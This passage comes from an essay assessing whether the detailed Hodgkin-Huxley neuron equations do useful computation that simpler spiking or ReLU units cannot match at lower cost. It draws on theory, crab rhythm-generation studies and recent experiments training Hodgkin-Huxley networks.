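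Another argument for simple neurons is that little information goes in and out of them. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found this suggestive, but a short question can take a lot of computation to answer. He gives the example of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits that took roughly 900 core-years to factor, while a neuron may receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits every second. Christiano made the same concession, with the example of a neuron that receives an encoded logical formula and signals whether it can be satisfied. Nobody thinks that neurons do this, but the number of bits doesn't rule it out, so one has to look at what the neuron is useful for.

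### Why universality leaves the matter open

Networks of very simple units can compute almost anything. *Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Maass, 1997) summarises the standard results. A network of threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough and 0 otherwise, can compute any function from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. A network of sigmoid units, which respond along a smooth S-shaped curve, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy. *Fast Sigmoidal Networks via Spiking Neurons* extends the approximation result to networks of noisy spiking neurons.

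So no such function strictly requires a Hodgkin-Huxley unit. But by the same reasoning nobody needs a multiplication circuit, because repeated addition gives the same answer. The theorems put no useful limit on the number of units, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The second condition therefore has to be about the amount of computation required. A feature of the Hodgkin-Huxley model counts in its favour if imitating that feature with simpler units takes more computation than running the model.

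The number of leaky integrate-and-fire units that one Hodgkin-Huxley unit would have to replace to justify its extra computation depends on whether computation is measured in operations or processor time. Izhikevich counted operations and found that one Hodgkin-Huxley unit takes as many operations as 240 leaky integrate-and-fire units, so it would have to replace at least that many. The processor times measured by Valadez-Godínez and colleagues lower that number to seven.

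If connections take much of the computation, a detailed unit can save computation by replacing even fewer simple ones. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs and the simulation performs one multiplication and one addition for each of them every millisecond. The inputs then take 2,000 operations per millisecond, compared with 1,200 for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, so a detailed unit that replaced just two simple ones would save computation. If the simulation instead processes a connection only when a spike arrives, and each input fires about once per second, only about one spike arrives per millisecond and the equations account for nearly all the operations. The argument is therefore much stronger for spiking networks that skip silent connections than for networks that update every connection at every step.

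### What a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron computes

The four equations give the voltage at every moment, but it's hard to tell from them which features of the input make the neuron spike. Agüera y Arcas, Fairhall and Bialek (2002), in *Computation in a single neuron*, tried to find out by treating the model as an unknown device. They injected a rapidly fluctuating random current into the single-compartment model, using its 1952 constants, and examined the current that preceded each spike.

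They represented the recent history of the current by 200 successive samples, which makes each history a point in a 200-dimensional space. The neuron may ignore most of those dimensions. If so, whether it fires at time t₀ depends on only a few filtered versions of the current:

```
s1 = ∫ f1(t) I(t0 − t) dt,   s2 = ∫ f2(t) I(t0 − t) dt,   ...
P(spike at t0 | current) = P(spike) · g(s1, s2, ..., sK)
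```

Each filter f picks out one feature of the input, such as its recent average or how fast it is rising, and g turns the features into a probability of firing. A leaky integrate-and-fire unit has a filter that decays exponentially into the past.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found the filters by comparing the currents that came before spikes with the currents at other times. The variance of the two sets differs only along directions that affect spiking, where the currents before spikes vary either less or more than usual. These directions are the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues of the difference between the two covariance matrices, and for suitably random input the number of such eigenvalues is the number of relevant features. They analysed only isolated spikes, those that followed at least 60 ms without a spike, because each spike affects when the next one can occur.

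Of the two features that stood out, the first closely resembled the average current before a spike, which swings upward, and the second was close to the derivative of the first. Both respond to changes in the current, and no weighted sum of them would produce an integrator. For isolated spikes, the model therefore behaves roughly as an edge detector, which reacts to a sudden rise in the current and depends little on the running total.

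Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured, in bits, how well this description captures spike timing. Since the model is deterministic, the full history of the current fixes each spike time exactly. For ordinary spikes, this history provides −log₂(rΔt) bits per spike, where r is the firing rate and Δt is the time precision. At 10 spikes per second and 1 ms precision, that is about 6.6 bits. For isolated spikes, they subtracted the information that the preceding silence already provides. They then calculated how many of the available bits the reduced description keeps.

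| Description of the input | Most information captured | Best share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Average current before a spike | about 3.2 bits | lower than with two features |
| Two linear features | about 4.1 bits | 75%, at a precision of about 3 ms |
| Curved two-dimensional surface | about 4.8 bits | about 90%, at a precision of about 1 ms |

For the curved version, they sorted 80,000 spikes into eight groups by how strongly the current matched the average pattern, and calculated a separate average for each group. The pattern that best predicts a spike changed with the strength of the match. Two numbers are enough to locate a point on the surface, but the surface bends through at least four further directions of the input space, so no two fixed filters can describe it fully.

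The result also rules out a simple filter followed by a threshold. In that model, the voltage has to be rising when it crosses the threshold, so the currents before spikes should nearly all fall on one side along the second feature. Instead, they fell on both sides almost equally often and varied more than usual. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues said the computation had "surprising richness".

This counts only partly against Christiano. It shows that a plain integrator is a poor description of the 1952 model, but a device that reacts to sudden rises and adjusts slightly for their shape isn't an unusual component, and a two-variable model that oscillates below threshold also responds to change. However, a compact description can still take a lot of computation. Applying two filters afresh to 200 past samples takes about 800 operations, while one step of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations takes 120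 by Izhikevich's count. Solving a small set of differential equations is an efficient way to keep track of past input, which is a reason to include some internal dynamics, but not these four equations in particular.

The description misses about a tenth of the timing information at 1 ms resolution, and it leaves out how spikes affect one another. These interactions matter most when the neuron receives a steady current and tends to fire repeatedly, and the model's behavior also looks more like memory under that condition.

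### What spike timing adds

Maass proved that a single spiking neuron can compute some functions that would take a network of hundreds of standard artificial units. This result and related theory seem at first to refute Christiano.

One of these functions is coincidence detection, which takes two lists of bits, x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, and outputs 1 if some pair has xᵢ = yᵢ = 1. A single threshold unit can't compute this even for two pairs. It would have to fire when only x₁ and y₁ are 1, and when only x₂ and y₂ are 1, so its four weights would have to add up to at least twice the threshold. But it would also have to not fire when only x₁ and y₂ are 1, or when only x₂ and y₁ are 1, so the same weights would have to add up to less than twice the threshold.

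A spiking neuron gets around this with delays. Suppose each input spike raises the voltage by one unit for 2 ms, and the neuron fires at 1.5 units. Both inputs in a pair have the same delay: 1 ms for the first pair, 4 ms for the second and 7 ms for the third. If x₁, y₂ and x₃ are 1 and the rest are 0, the pulses arrive separately, so the voltage never exceeds one unit and the neuron doesn't fire. If y₃ is also 1, two pulses arrive together at 7 ms and the neuron fires. This works for any number of pairs, even with small timing errors.

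Maass showed that a network needs at least n/log₂(n + 1) threshold units to compute this function for n pairs, or about 100 units for 1,000 pairs. The spiking neuron does save units, but it saves less computation than the unit count suggests. A conventional network can use one unit per pair and one more to combine the results, and each unit in the first group needs only two connections. The spiking neuron also has to process the pairs one at a time, so with pairs 3 ms apart, it would take about three seconds to check 1,000 of them.

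His other example gives a larger gap. In element distinctness, the inputs are real numbers, and the output should be 1 if two of them are equal and 0 if all of them differ by at least 1. Either output is acceptable in other cases. If each input neuron signals its number by when it fires, equal numbers produce simultaneous pulses, which a single neuron can again detect. A network of sigmoid units needs at least (n − 4)/2 − 1 hidden units (those between the input and the output). Maass thought it unrealistic that two pulses would be enough to make a cortical neuron fire, so he also analysed a version in which two blocks of three inputs have to coincide. For that version, with 10,000 inputs, a common estimate for the number of synapses on a neuron, the sigmoid network needs at least 1,663 hidden units.

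But none of this depends on ion channels. Maass's neuron adds up pulses and fires at a threshold. He assumes in his examples that it hasn't fired recently, so they don't use the refractory period either. *Noisy Spiking Neurons with Temporal Coding have more Computational Power* (Maass, 1996) proves a similar advantage for noisy neurons over sigmoid networks of the same size. Maass described the model in that paper as basically a reformulation of leaky integrate-and-fire.

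An even simpler unit can solve element distinctness. Suppose that a plain threshold unit receives the same spikes and resets at the start of each short time bin. Equal numbers put two spikes in the same bin, and if the bins are short enough, numbers that differ by 1 or more never do. The unit fires if two spikes arrive in any one bin, so it solves the problem without memory of earlier bins. The 1,663 hidden units are needed only in a network that receives all the numbers at once and does not use timing.

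The shape of the response does matter in one of Maass's results. No network of neurons whose pulses switch abruptly on and off, like those in the examples above, can test whether x₁ + x₂ = x₃ for real-valued inputs, although three threshold units can. If the pulses instead rise and fall along sloping lines, they can shift the time of the output spike smoothly, which lets a small fixed number of neurons imitate any threshold unit. Added detail therefore gives a unit new powers here, at least in an idealised setting where exact equality makes sense, but the only detail needed is a sloping pulse, which a leaky integrate-and-fire unit already has.

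### How much a unit's dynamics can vary its function

*VC Dimension of an Integrate-and-Fire Neuron Model* (Zador and Pearlmutter, 1996) analyzes single-neuron computation using the VC dimension. (Zador, a neuroscientist, later told Carlsmith that something like an integrate-and-fire model is probably enough.) The VC dimension of a device is the largest number M of inputs that it can sort into "spike" and "no spike" in all 2^M possible ways when we adjust its parameters. A device with a high VC dimension can therefore learn a wide variety of functions.

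Their device was a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with two adjustable parameters, the threshold and the time constant τ with which its voltage decays. If the input is a waveform sampled N times at intervals of Δt, the voltage at the end is

```
V = I0 + I1 w + I2 w² + ... + I(N−1) w^(N−1),   where w = exp(−Δt/τ)
```

For a fixed input this is a polynomial in w, and with the threshold at zero, the unit's output can change only where the polynomial crosses zero. An input with about N samples allows about N crossings, so M inputs allow about NM crossings and NM + 1 different labellings. To produce all 2^M labellings, each input therefore needs roughly (2^M − 1)/M samples. That is about 103 samples per input for ten inputs and more than 52,000 per input for twenty.

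The VC dimension thus grows only with the logarithm of the input's bandwidth, and Zador and Pearlmutter expected it to be quite small in any physical system because noise limits the bandwidth. If all the inputs are excitatory, the VC dimension is 1. Most of the variety in what a neuron can compute comes from its connections. Maass cites a result that a simple spiking neuron has a VC dimension proportional to n if it has n adjustable weights, and proportional to n log n if it has n adjustable delays.

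This is indirect evidence for Christiano's view. A Hodgkin-Huxley unit has more adjustable parameters than a time constant and a threshold, and the polynomial argument doesn't cover its nonlinear gates. A small VC dimension also limits only how many different functions a unit can compute as its parameters change, not how hard each function is to compute.

### Candidate features

If spike timing doesn't distinguish the Hodgkin-Huxley model from simpler ones, one of its less familiar behaviours might. Most of these behaviours have a plausible use, so the difficulty is in meeting condition (b).

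When a neuron adapts, its firing slows under constant input. This gives more weight to changes than to steady levels, which helps if the steady level is uninteresting. Carlsmith thought adaptation could plausibly matter for performing tasks. An integrate-and-fire unit needs only the adaptation variable w to adapt, whereas the 1952 Hodgkin-Huxley model adapts very little.

Carlsmith also mentioned that some neurons fire later when the input is weaker, so the timing of the spike encodes the strength of the input. A model needs only one variable to reproduce this. In the quadratic integrate-and-fire model, the voltage changes very slowly just above the threshold, so a weak input takes much longer to produce a spike than a strong one.

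**Resonance.** A neuron that responds only to pulses at the right interval could let a sender choose which of several receivers to address by changing the gap between its spikes. A single smooth voltage equation can't do this. Under constant input each voltage has only one rate of change, so the voltage can't pass through the same value once on the way up and again on the way down, as an oscillation must. Two variables are enough. In the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, ignoring the exponential term near rest, the voltage oscillates when

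```
4a / (C τw) > (gL/C − 1/τw)²
```

If the voltage and w have equal time constants, the right-hand side is zero and any positive a will do.

The same two equations also produce rebound spikes, which a neuron fires when inhibition stops. These spikes can mark the end of a signal, and two such neurons that inhibit each other can fire alternately. During a long inhibitory current, w drifts below zero, and it takes a while to recover after the current stops. Until it does, the term −w acts as an excitatory current and can push the voltage over the threshold.

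Bistability is the most computer-like behaviour of the 1952 model. With a small steady current, the model can either stay silent or fire repeatedly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues set the current to 0.11 nA, added some noise and found that fluctuations at a certain frequency switched the neuron between the two states. They compared it to a flip-flop, the electronic circuit that stores one bit, except that the exact spike times in the firing state also carried information about the input.

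But one variable can also store a bit. The quadratic model dV/dt = V² − 1 rests at V = −1 and has its threshold at V = 1. If each spike resets the voltage to 2, which is above the threshold, the neuron keeps firing without further input once it has started. An inhibitory pulse that pushes the voltage below 1 returns the neuron to rest. A designer could also store the bit in the wiring by connecting two logic gates in a loop.

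**Bursting.** A burst can be distinguished from single spikes, so it can carry a separate message. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, the 1952 model doesn't produce the compound bursts seen in many neurons, because they depend on additional channels. The quadratic model can produce them with an added variable w, as before. Each reset leaves the voltage above the threshold, so the neuron keeps firing until w has built up enough to stop it. The cycle starts again when w has decayed.

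Each of these features would refute the argument if the only simpler alternative were a ReLU, a unit that outputs its summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Some would still refute it if the alternative were a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. None refutes it if the alternatives include models with two variables and a reset. Christiano's reasoning is therefore stronger evidence that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are unnecessary than that a neuron needs no internal dynamics.

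### Rhythms in the crab's stomach

In rhythm generation, biologists know what the neurons are for. For example, a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and other decapod crustaceans produces repeating patterns of spikes that control the animal's muscles. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University who has studied this circuit for decades, reports in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020) that she and her collaborators have replicated its rhythms with single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley-type models.

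That establishes condition (a), since the model clearly works as a component of a rhythm generator. Carlsmith doubted that the circuit needed neuron models at all. If the units only need to become active in a regular sequence, one can program that sequence directly. The exact biophysics also seems to matter little. He cites a 2004 study in which Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit. Very different synapse strengths and cell properties gave very similar rhythms.

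Marder agrees that the basic three-phase rhythm isn't hard to model, but she thinks most models miss the change from one mode of operation to another. An animal can walk slowly or quickly and eventually changes gait, and it must not fall over or stop breathing during these changes. She says that if a model includes only three of a neuron's eight types of ion channel, it has "nasty bifurcations", where the behaviour changes abruptly. One hypothesis is that neurons have many channels with overlapping functions because the overlap smooths these transitions.

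Of all the candidates, this is the closest to what Christiano asked for, because it includes both a function (keeping a rhythm intact while its speed and form change) and a feature that reduced models lack. It's still an awkward counterexample. The 1952 model has only two voltage-gated channel types, so if Marder is right, it is also too simple, and her point favours more detailed relatives of the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

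The other reason is that a poor imitation of a crab neuron may be a different thing from a poor rhythm generator. An engineer could use a single variable φ that runs around a cycle at an adjustable speed, with each muscle active during a fixed part of the cycle:

```
dφ/dt = ω(t)
```

In the engineer's version, doubling ω doubles the speed of the rhythm without causing a bifurcation or changing the order and proportions of its phases. Marder asks how the crab keeps its phases constant when every ion channel has a different time constant. This problem doesn't arise in the engineer's version, which has no ion channels. Some of the biological detail may exist to manage problems caused by other biological detail.

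One equation wouldn't replace the whole circuit, though. The crab's rhythms also respond to about thirty neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons behave, and a controller that handled all their effects smoothly would be more complicated. It is hard to estimate how much more, because the biological mechanisms behind the transitions are not well understood.

### What artificial networks suggest

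Artificial neural networks perform complex tasks with units that have no channels, no spikes and usually no internal state. Christiano points out that a ReLU takes less computation than a FLOP and needs many fewer transistors than a multiplication of the same precision. Carlsmith adds that the choice of nonlinear function is to some extent interchangeable. A network can use sigmoids instead of ReLUs, with somewhat different advantages and drawbacks. If the same holds for neurons, their inputs must pass through some nonlinearity, but the details of spike generation are unimportant. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that models with biophysical detail had no comparable practical success.

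This is decent evidence that intelligence doesn't require complicated units, but weaker evidence on whether they would help. Sigmoids and ReLUs both compute their output from the current input alone, so swapping one for the other doesn't test the effect of giving a unit its own memory. In networks that process sequences step by step, the choice of unit has mattered more. Long short-term memory units, which hold an internal value controlled by learned gates, made it much easier to learn dependencies across long sequences than plain sigmoid units did. Transformers, which later replaced them in most language tasks, use units without memory and give the network direct access to earlier inputs. So the value of a unit's internal dynamics can depend on the architecture.

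Simple units have succeeded in practice partly because researchers have put enormous effort into training networks of them on suitable hardware, and very little into training networks of biophysical units.

### How much a failed search shows

The argument's weakest step is from "it is hard to describe such a function" to "there probably isn't one". Failing to find a function is good evidence against one only if the search would probably have found it. That is probably true of a component that engineers choose deliberately, such as a flip-flop, because they choose it for a purpose they can describe.

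Neurons acquire their roles through evolution and learning, which can work even if nobody can describe the result. Most units inside a trained artificial network have no role that a programmer would have thought of in advance. Learning could similarly come to rely on a mixture of a neuron's properties that looks useless in isolation, such as a slight resonance together with a refractory period of a certain length. The feature-by-feature test can't rule this out, because it takes each behaviour alone and checks only whether a simpler model has a behaviour of the same kind.

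Zador's example of the early belief that networks needed smooth S-shaped units supports the view that units are interchangeable, but it also shows that experts can misjudge which properties of a unit matter. In that case they overrated a detail, but they could equally well underrate one. Marder argues more generally that, in biology, one can't tell whether a simplification has removed something fundamental without knowing what the piece of nervous system being simplified has to do.

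Still, the possibility of an undiscovered use is little reason to expect one, since any extra complexity in any unit might have a use that nobody has thought of. Simpler models have turned out to provide the uses that people can name with less computation. The reductions to two variables preserve most of the spikes as well as the named behaviours, so anything else a learning process exploited would have to lie in the small differences that remain and survive the noise in real ion channels. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite simulations in which that noise limits the precision of spike timing to 1 or 2 ms. A hidden advantage of the 1952 equations over a good two-variable model is therefore unlikely, though this gives much less reason to prefer a ReLU to either of them. A fairer search would train networks of detailed and simple units on the same tasks, with equal computation, and see whether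 the learning algorithm finds a use for the detail.

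## What happens when networks are trained with Hodgkin-Huxley units

Researchers can now train networks of Hodgkin-Huxley units by gradient descent, the method used to train most modern artificial neural networks, and so test whether learning can make use of the model's detail. The trained networks work, and in some tests they outperform networks of leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) units. But LIF units are a weak baseline, so outperforming them doesn't show that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are necessary.

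### Differentiating through a spike

Gradient descent requires an estimate of how a small change in each parameter would change the network's error. To get one, a programmer first turns the differential equations into an update rule that calculates each unit's state from its state one time step earlier. The simulation is then a long chain of arithmetic, and the chain rule of calculus carries the error backwards along it. If s(t) is the state at step t and L is the error,

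```
dL/ds(t) = ∂L/∂s(t) + dL/ds(t+1) · ∂s(t+1)/∂s(t)
```

The first term is the direct effect of the present state on the error, and the second is its effect through the next state. This method is called backpropagation through time.

The Hodgkin-Huxley equations are awkward to turn into an update rule because they are stiff, meaning that some variables change much faster than others and force the whole simulation to take short steps. Near the peak of a spike the membrane conductance is so high that the voltage has a time constant of only 0.02 to 0.03 ms, while h and n take milliseconds to recover. Forward Euler overshoots when the step is longer than the time constant, and its errors grow when the step is more than twice as long. Exponential Euler avoids this by holding the rates fixed during each step and solving the resulting equation exactly:

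```
x(t + Δt) = x∞ + (x(t) − x∞) exp(−Δt/τ)
```

Here x is m, h or n, and x∞ and τ are its steady value and time constant at the present voltage. x never overshoots x∞, however long the step. *BrainFuse* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software platform that trains Hodgkin-Huxley networks with this method, which trades some accuracy for longer steps.

Spikes cause a different problem. An LIF unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its derivative is undefined there and zero everywhere else. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient, which keeps the real spikes in the forward simulation but uses the derivative of a smooth curve in place of the jump in the backward calculation (*Sustainable AI*, 2025). The reset is also discontinuous, and *General Self-Prediction Enhancement for Spiking Neurons* (2026) recommends leaving it out of the backward calculation because this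 makes training more stable.

A Hodgkin-Huxley unit has a smooth voltage and no reset, but networks of these units can still be hard to train. If the units communicate by discrete spikes, the programmer still needs a rule for when a spike has occurred, and that rule introduces a jump. Smooth equations can also have unhelpful gradients. The peak voltage depends extremely steeply on the size of a shock near the threshold and much less on either side of it. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*, a review of brain-inspired hardware, describes Hodgkin-Huxley networks as harder to train than networks of other neuron models.

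### Training detailed neurons at scale

*Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim et al., 2025) showed that these difficulties are manageable even for neurons with branching dendrites. Its simulator uses implicit Euler, which stays stable when the equations are stiff because it evaluates the rates at the end of each step instead of the beginning. Backpropagation normally stores every intermediate state, which can take terabytes of memory for a large network. Jaxley stores only some states and recalculates the others as needed. Calculating the gradient took 3 to 20 times as much computation as running the simulation.

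Deistler and colleagues built a network of 2,000 detailed neurons with a million synapses. Simulating 200 ms of activity took 8,000 steps and 21 seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU). Calculating the gradient for all 3.2 million parameters took 144 seconds. Estimating the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would have taken more than two years.

They also trained a recurrent network, which learned working-memory tasks, and a network of detailed neurons with 100,000 parameters, which learned a computer vision task. In a smaller experiment, they trained the 72 parameters of a single neuron with a cell body and two dendrites. The neuron learned to spike when one dendrite received a strong current and the other a weak one, but to stay silent when both received intermediate currents.

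No single threshold unit can do the same if the intermediate current is the average of the strong and weak ones. The weighted sum for the intermediate pattern would be the average of the sums for the two patterns that must make the unit fire, so it would also exceed the threshold. But two ReLUs and a threshold unit can solve the problem in a handful of operations. One ReLU computes the first current minus the second, the other computes the reverse, and the threshold unit adds the results. The trained neuron therefore meets condition (a), since it is a working component, but this task gives no reason to think it meets condition (b).

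Deistler and colleagues mainly wanted a tool for fitting models to recordings and studying biological mechanisms. That purpose requires the biological detail, whether or not a simpler unit could do the task with less computation.

### How many simple units one detailed unit must replace

In *Network model with internal complexity bridges artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) say a network can be made more capable by adding units, which they call external complexity, or by making each unit richer, which they call internal complexity. They built a network in which every neuron is a Hodgkin-Huxley model, and they say they prove that its dynamics and performance can be equivalent to those of a larger LIF network. This claim bears directly on Christiano's. According to Xinhua's *Chinese Scientists Establish Brain-Inspired Network Model to Bridge AI, Neuroscience*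 (2024), the institute behind the work presented the approach as an answer to large models' heavy use of computing resources.

One LIF unit is unlikely to match a Hodgkin-Huxley unit, which has four variables to record its past input instead of one. Condition (b) depends on whether the smaller network takes less computation, which can't be determined from the number of units alone.

A simple calculation gives an idea of when it would. Suppose that a network of N LIF units is fully connected, so that it has N² connections (counting each unit's connection to itself), and that each connection takes one operation per millisecond. By Izhikevich's counts, an LIF unit takes another 5 operations per millisecond and a Hodgkin-Huxley unit takes 1,200. Suppose also that one Hodgkin-Huxley unit replaces k LIF units with no loss of performance. The costs per millisecond are

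```
LIF network:             N² + 5N
Hodgkin-Huxley network:  (N/k)² + 1,200 (N/k)
```

The two are equal when

```
N = (1,200/k − 5) / (1 − 1/k²)
```

If k is 4, an illustrative assumption rather than a measured figure, the detailed network takes less computation only when it replaces more than about 315 LIF units. The break-even point rises to about 790 units if k is 2 and falls to about 116 if k is 10. The detailed network takes less computation at large sizes because a network with a quarter as many units has only a sixteenth as many connections.

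But this depends on updating every connection every millisecond. If the simulation skips silent connections and each unit fires once per second, the average connection takes a thousandth of an operation per millisecond. The break-even point for k = 4 then rises a thousandfold, to about 315,000 units. The table gives the operations per millisecond for both cases.

| LIF units replaced | LIF, every connection updated | Hodgkin-Huxley, every connection updated | LIF, spikes only | Hodgkin-Huxley, spikes only |
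|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,500 | 30,600 | 510 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 million | 0.36 million | 6,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 9.3 million | 150,000 | 3.0 million |

At these sizes, full connectivity makes the detailed units compare more favorably with simple ones than realistic connectivity would. Each unit in a fully connected network of 315,000 units has 315,000 inputs, while Carlsmith estimates that real neurons have 1,000 to 10,000. With 10,000 inputs that each fire once per second, about ten spikes reach a unit every millisecond. An LIF unit then takes about 15 operations per millisecond in total, and a Hodgkin-Huxley unit with the same number of inputs takes about 1,210. The Hodgkin-Huxley unit would have to replace about 81 LIF units to match their total number of operations.

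*Network-Optimised Spiking Neural Network for Event-Driven Networking* (2025) cites results in which trained Hodgkin-Huxley networks reached competitive accuracy on standard benchmarks with very sparse spiking. Sparse spiking reduces the computation for connections, so the 1,200 operations each unit takes become a larger share of the total and are harder to justify.

Comparing the units by processor time changes the break-even point again. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues measured a sevenfold ratio, so the detailed unit takes the equivalent of 35 operations and the simple unit takes 5. For k = 4, the break-even point is then only four units with full updating and about 4,000 with spikes only. So He and colleagues could be right that internal complexity saves resources on some hardware and for some networks. However, all of these figures assume equal performance and compare the Hodgkin-Huxley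 unit only with the LIF unit.

### A test with noisy inputs

Chen and colleagues compared trained networks more directly, although their work isn't an independent check on the 2024 claim, because the two papers share three authors. They trained Hodgkin-Huxley, LIF and conventional artificial networks under the same conditions. The networks had to classify images, speech and recordings from event cameras (which register changes in brightness instead of whole frames), and divide time sequences into segments. Some of the images were fed in one pixel at a time, so the network had to remember earlier pixels.

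On clean data, the Hodgkin-Huxley networks performed about as well as the LIF networks or better. The difference was clearer when Chen and colleagues trained the networks on clean data and tested them with noise. The Hodgkin-Huxley network lost less accuracy than the LIF network under most of the image corruptions they tried. On SHD, a benchmark of spoken digits converted into spikes, added noise also changed the activity of a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron less than that of an LIF neuron.

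They explain this by the balance between a neuron's input and its own channel currents. If f(V, t) is the total channel current, the voltage equation is C dV/dt = I + f(V, t). Training adjusts the weights that produce I, so it can compensate for a larger capacitance C by making I larger in proportion. If one writes I = CJ, the equation becomes

```
dV/dt = J + f(V, t)/C
```

A smaller C therefore strengthens the effect of the channels relative to that of the input, so disturbances in the input have less influence on the voltage. Consistent with this, networks with a larger C lost more accuracy when Chen and colleagues added noise.

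But the networks were more accurate on clean data when the Hodgkin-Huxley dynamics had less influence, so the detail seems to have made them more robust but less accurate. Engineers can make the same trade in other ways, such as including noisy examples in training, and a fair test would allow the LIF networks to use them. The explanation also doesn't depend on sodium or potassium in particular. Any strong internal term f might have the same effect, including the cubic term in the FitzHugh-Nagumo model. Even an LIF unit has a leak that pulls its voltage back towards rest, and a shorter time constant makes the leak stronger, although it also shortens the unit's memory.

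The Hodgkin-Huxley networks took 1.58 times as long to train as the LIF networks, and Chen and colleagues estimate that a faster version of their code would reduce this to 1.31. They also needed about 1.2 times as much peak memory per neuron. These ratios are far below 240 partly because a GPU spends much of its time moving data and launching calculations, and the software reduces this overhead by combining operations. The software also replaces functions that are slow to compute with polynomials. At these ratios, a unit that really could replace four LIF units would save time on a GPU at almost any network size. However, training the LIF networks for 31 to 58% longer might have closed some of the gap in performance.

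Two further experiments tested how well each kind of unit could imitate biological neurons. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a single Hodgkin-Huxley unit to reproduce the output of a multi-compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell with 639 synapses. It matched the voltage more closely than an LIF unit did and reproduced more of the spikes at the correct times. This is expected, since the target was itself a simulation with ion channels, and an LIF unit doesn't represent the shape of a spike. In the second, networks of Hodgkin-Huxley units fitted recordings of activity in *C. elegans* better than LIF networks of the same depth and width, though with much larger errors than for the pyramidal cell. Both results matter more for brain emulation than for a task-functional model.

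Chen and colleagues also found a use for the model that resembles what Christiano asked for. The Hodgkin-Huxley unit fired in response to an oscillating input only if the frequency was within a certain range, which they could adjust by changing a time constant. The LIF unit responded most strongly to low frequencies and had no such range. They used a bank of Hodgkin-Huxley units with different settings to encrypt an image. They encoded each byte as a combination of frequency and amplitude, and recovered it from the pattern of units that fired. Very small errors in the key made the image unreadable, although this sensitivity alone doesn't make a cipher secure. The method relies on resonance, which a unit with only two variables can produce.

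Removing one detail, the noise inside the neurons, seems to help. *Characteristic columnar connectivity caters to cortical computation* repeated an earlier study of a simulated cortical circuit made of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with internal noise. Turning off the noise slightly improved performance on most tasks and considerably improved it on exclusive-or, in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With or without the noise, realistic wiring between the layers of cortex worked better than the alternatives.

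### Simpler units that remember

Many comparisons use the LIF unit because it is common and easy to train, but specialists in spiking networks don't regard it as the best simple unit. *Direct Training High-Performance Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), a review of the field, criticises the LIF unit for its limited range of dynamics and calls for more advanced units, which need not be as complicated as the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

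One alternative is the resonate-and-fire unit. Its state is a point (x, y) that rotates around the origin and gradually spirals inwards:

```
x(t + 1) = r (x cos φ − y sin φ) + I
y(t + 1) = r (x sin φ + y cos φ)
```

The unit spikes when one of the variables crosses a threshold. The angle φ sets the frequency it responds to most strongly, and r, which is slightly less than 1, sets how quickly the effect of an input fades. If each step lasts 1 ms, a unit with r = 0.98 and φ = 0.126 resonates at about 20 Hz, and the effect of an input fades over about 50 ms. Since r cos φ and r sin φ are constants, each step takes about eight operations, including the comparison with the threshold. *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics for Computational Neuroscience* (2025) recommends starting with the resonate-and-fire or LIF unit, which both run faster than more complex models.

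Another is the adaptive LIF unit, whose recovery variable lets it adapt, resonate or do both. *Advancing Spatio-Temporal Processing in Spiking Neural Networks through Adaptation* (2024) reports that a trained network of these units reached 97.08% accuracy on SHD, the spoken-digit benchmark that Chen and colleagues also used. This accuracy shows that a network can perform well on a task that depends on timing with only two variables per unit. After training, some units oscillated in response to a brief input and others didn't, and the strength of adaptation varied within each group. Units that neither oscillated nor adapted much were equivalent to plain LIF units. This mixture partly reflects the values from which training started, so it doesn't prove that every type was useful.

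Some researchers have also given units a memory without using spikes or backpropagation. The Simons Foundation's *Biological Brains Inspire a New Building Block for Artificial Neural Networks* describes rectified spectral units, an alternative to ReLUs developed by Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute in New York. Each unit picks out the features of its recent input that best predict what comes next. When the team trained a network of these units on videos of photographs drifting in different directions, it developed filters that weight inputs by when they arrived, and units that respond only to motion in one direction. Both resemble parts of the fruit fly's visual system. The network has passed only this proof-of-principle test, so there is no evidence yet that it can compete on harder tasks. Still, the example suggests that a unit can benefit from using its input history,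 as biological neurons do, without simulating ion channels.

These alternatives change how much better a Hodgkin-Huxley unit must be to justify its extra computation. Izhikevich's two-variable model takes 13 operations per millisecond at a step of 1 ms, and *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026) still describes it as accurate enough at that step for large simulations that aren't about ion channels. If one such unit could also replace four LIF units, which together take 20 operations per millisecond, it would take fewer operations at every network size, even before counting the savings on connections. In a sparsely spiking network, where connections take little computation, a Hodgkin-Huxley unit would have to replace about 90 two-variable units to justify its extra computation. But Skocik and Long's results suggest that the two models might take about the same processor time when both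 have to be accurate, in which case a small advantage in performance would be enough. A direct test would be to train both on SHD with the same processor time, and to repeat the noise experiment with adaptive units in place of plain LIF ones.

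## The reply that only the whole input-output map matters

Christiano's argument is about the mechanism that turns a neuron's input current into spikes, while Carlsmith's reply is about the whole cell. Someone can accept that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are useless as a computational building block and still hold that reproducing a neuron takes a lot of compute, because thousands of inputs interact in its dendrites before any spike occurs.

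The input-output map can be split into two stages:

```
I(t) = D(all synaptic inputs up to time t)
output spikes = G(I)
```

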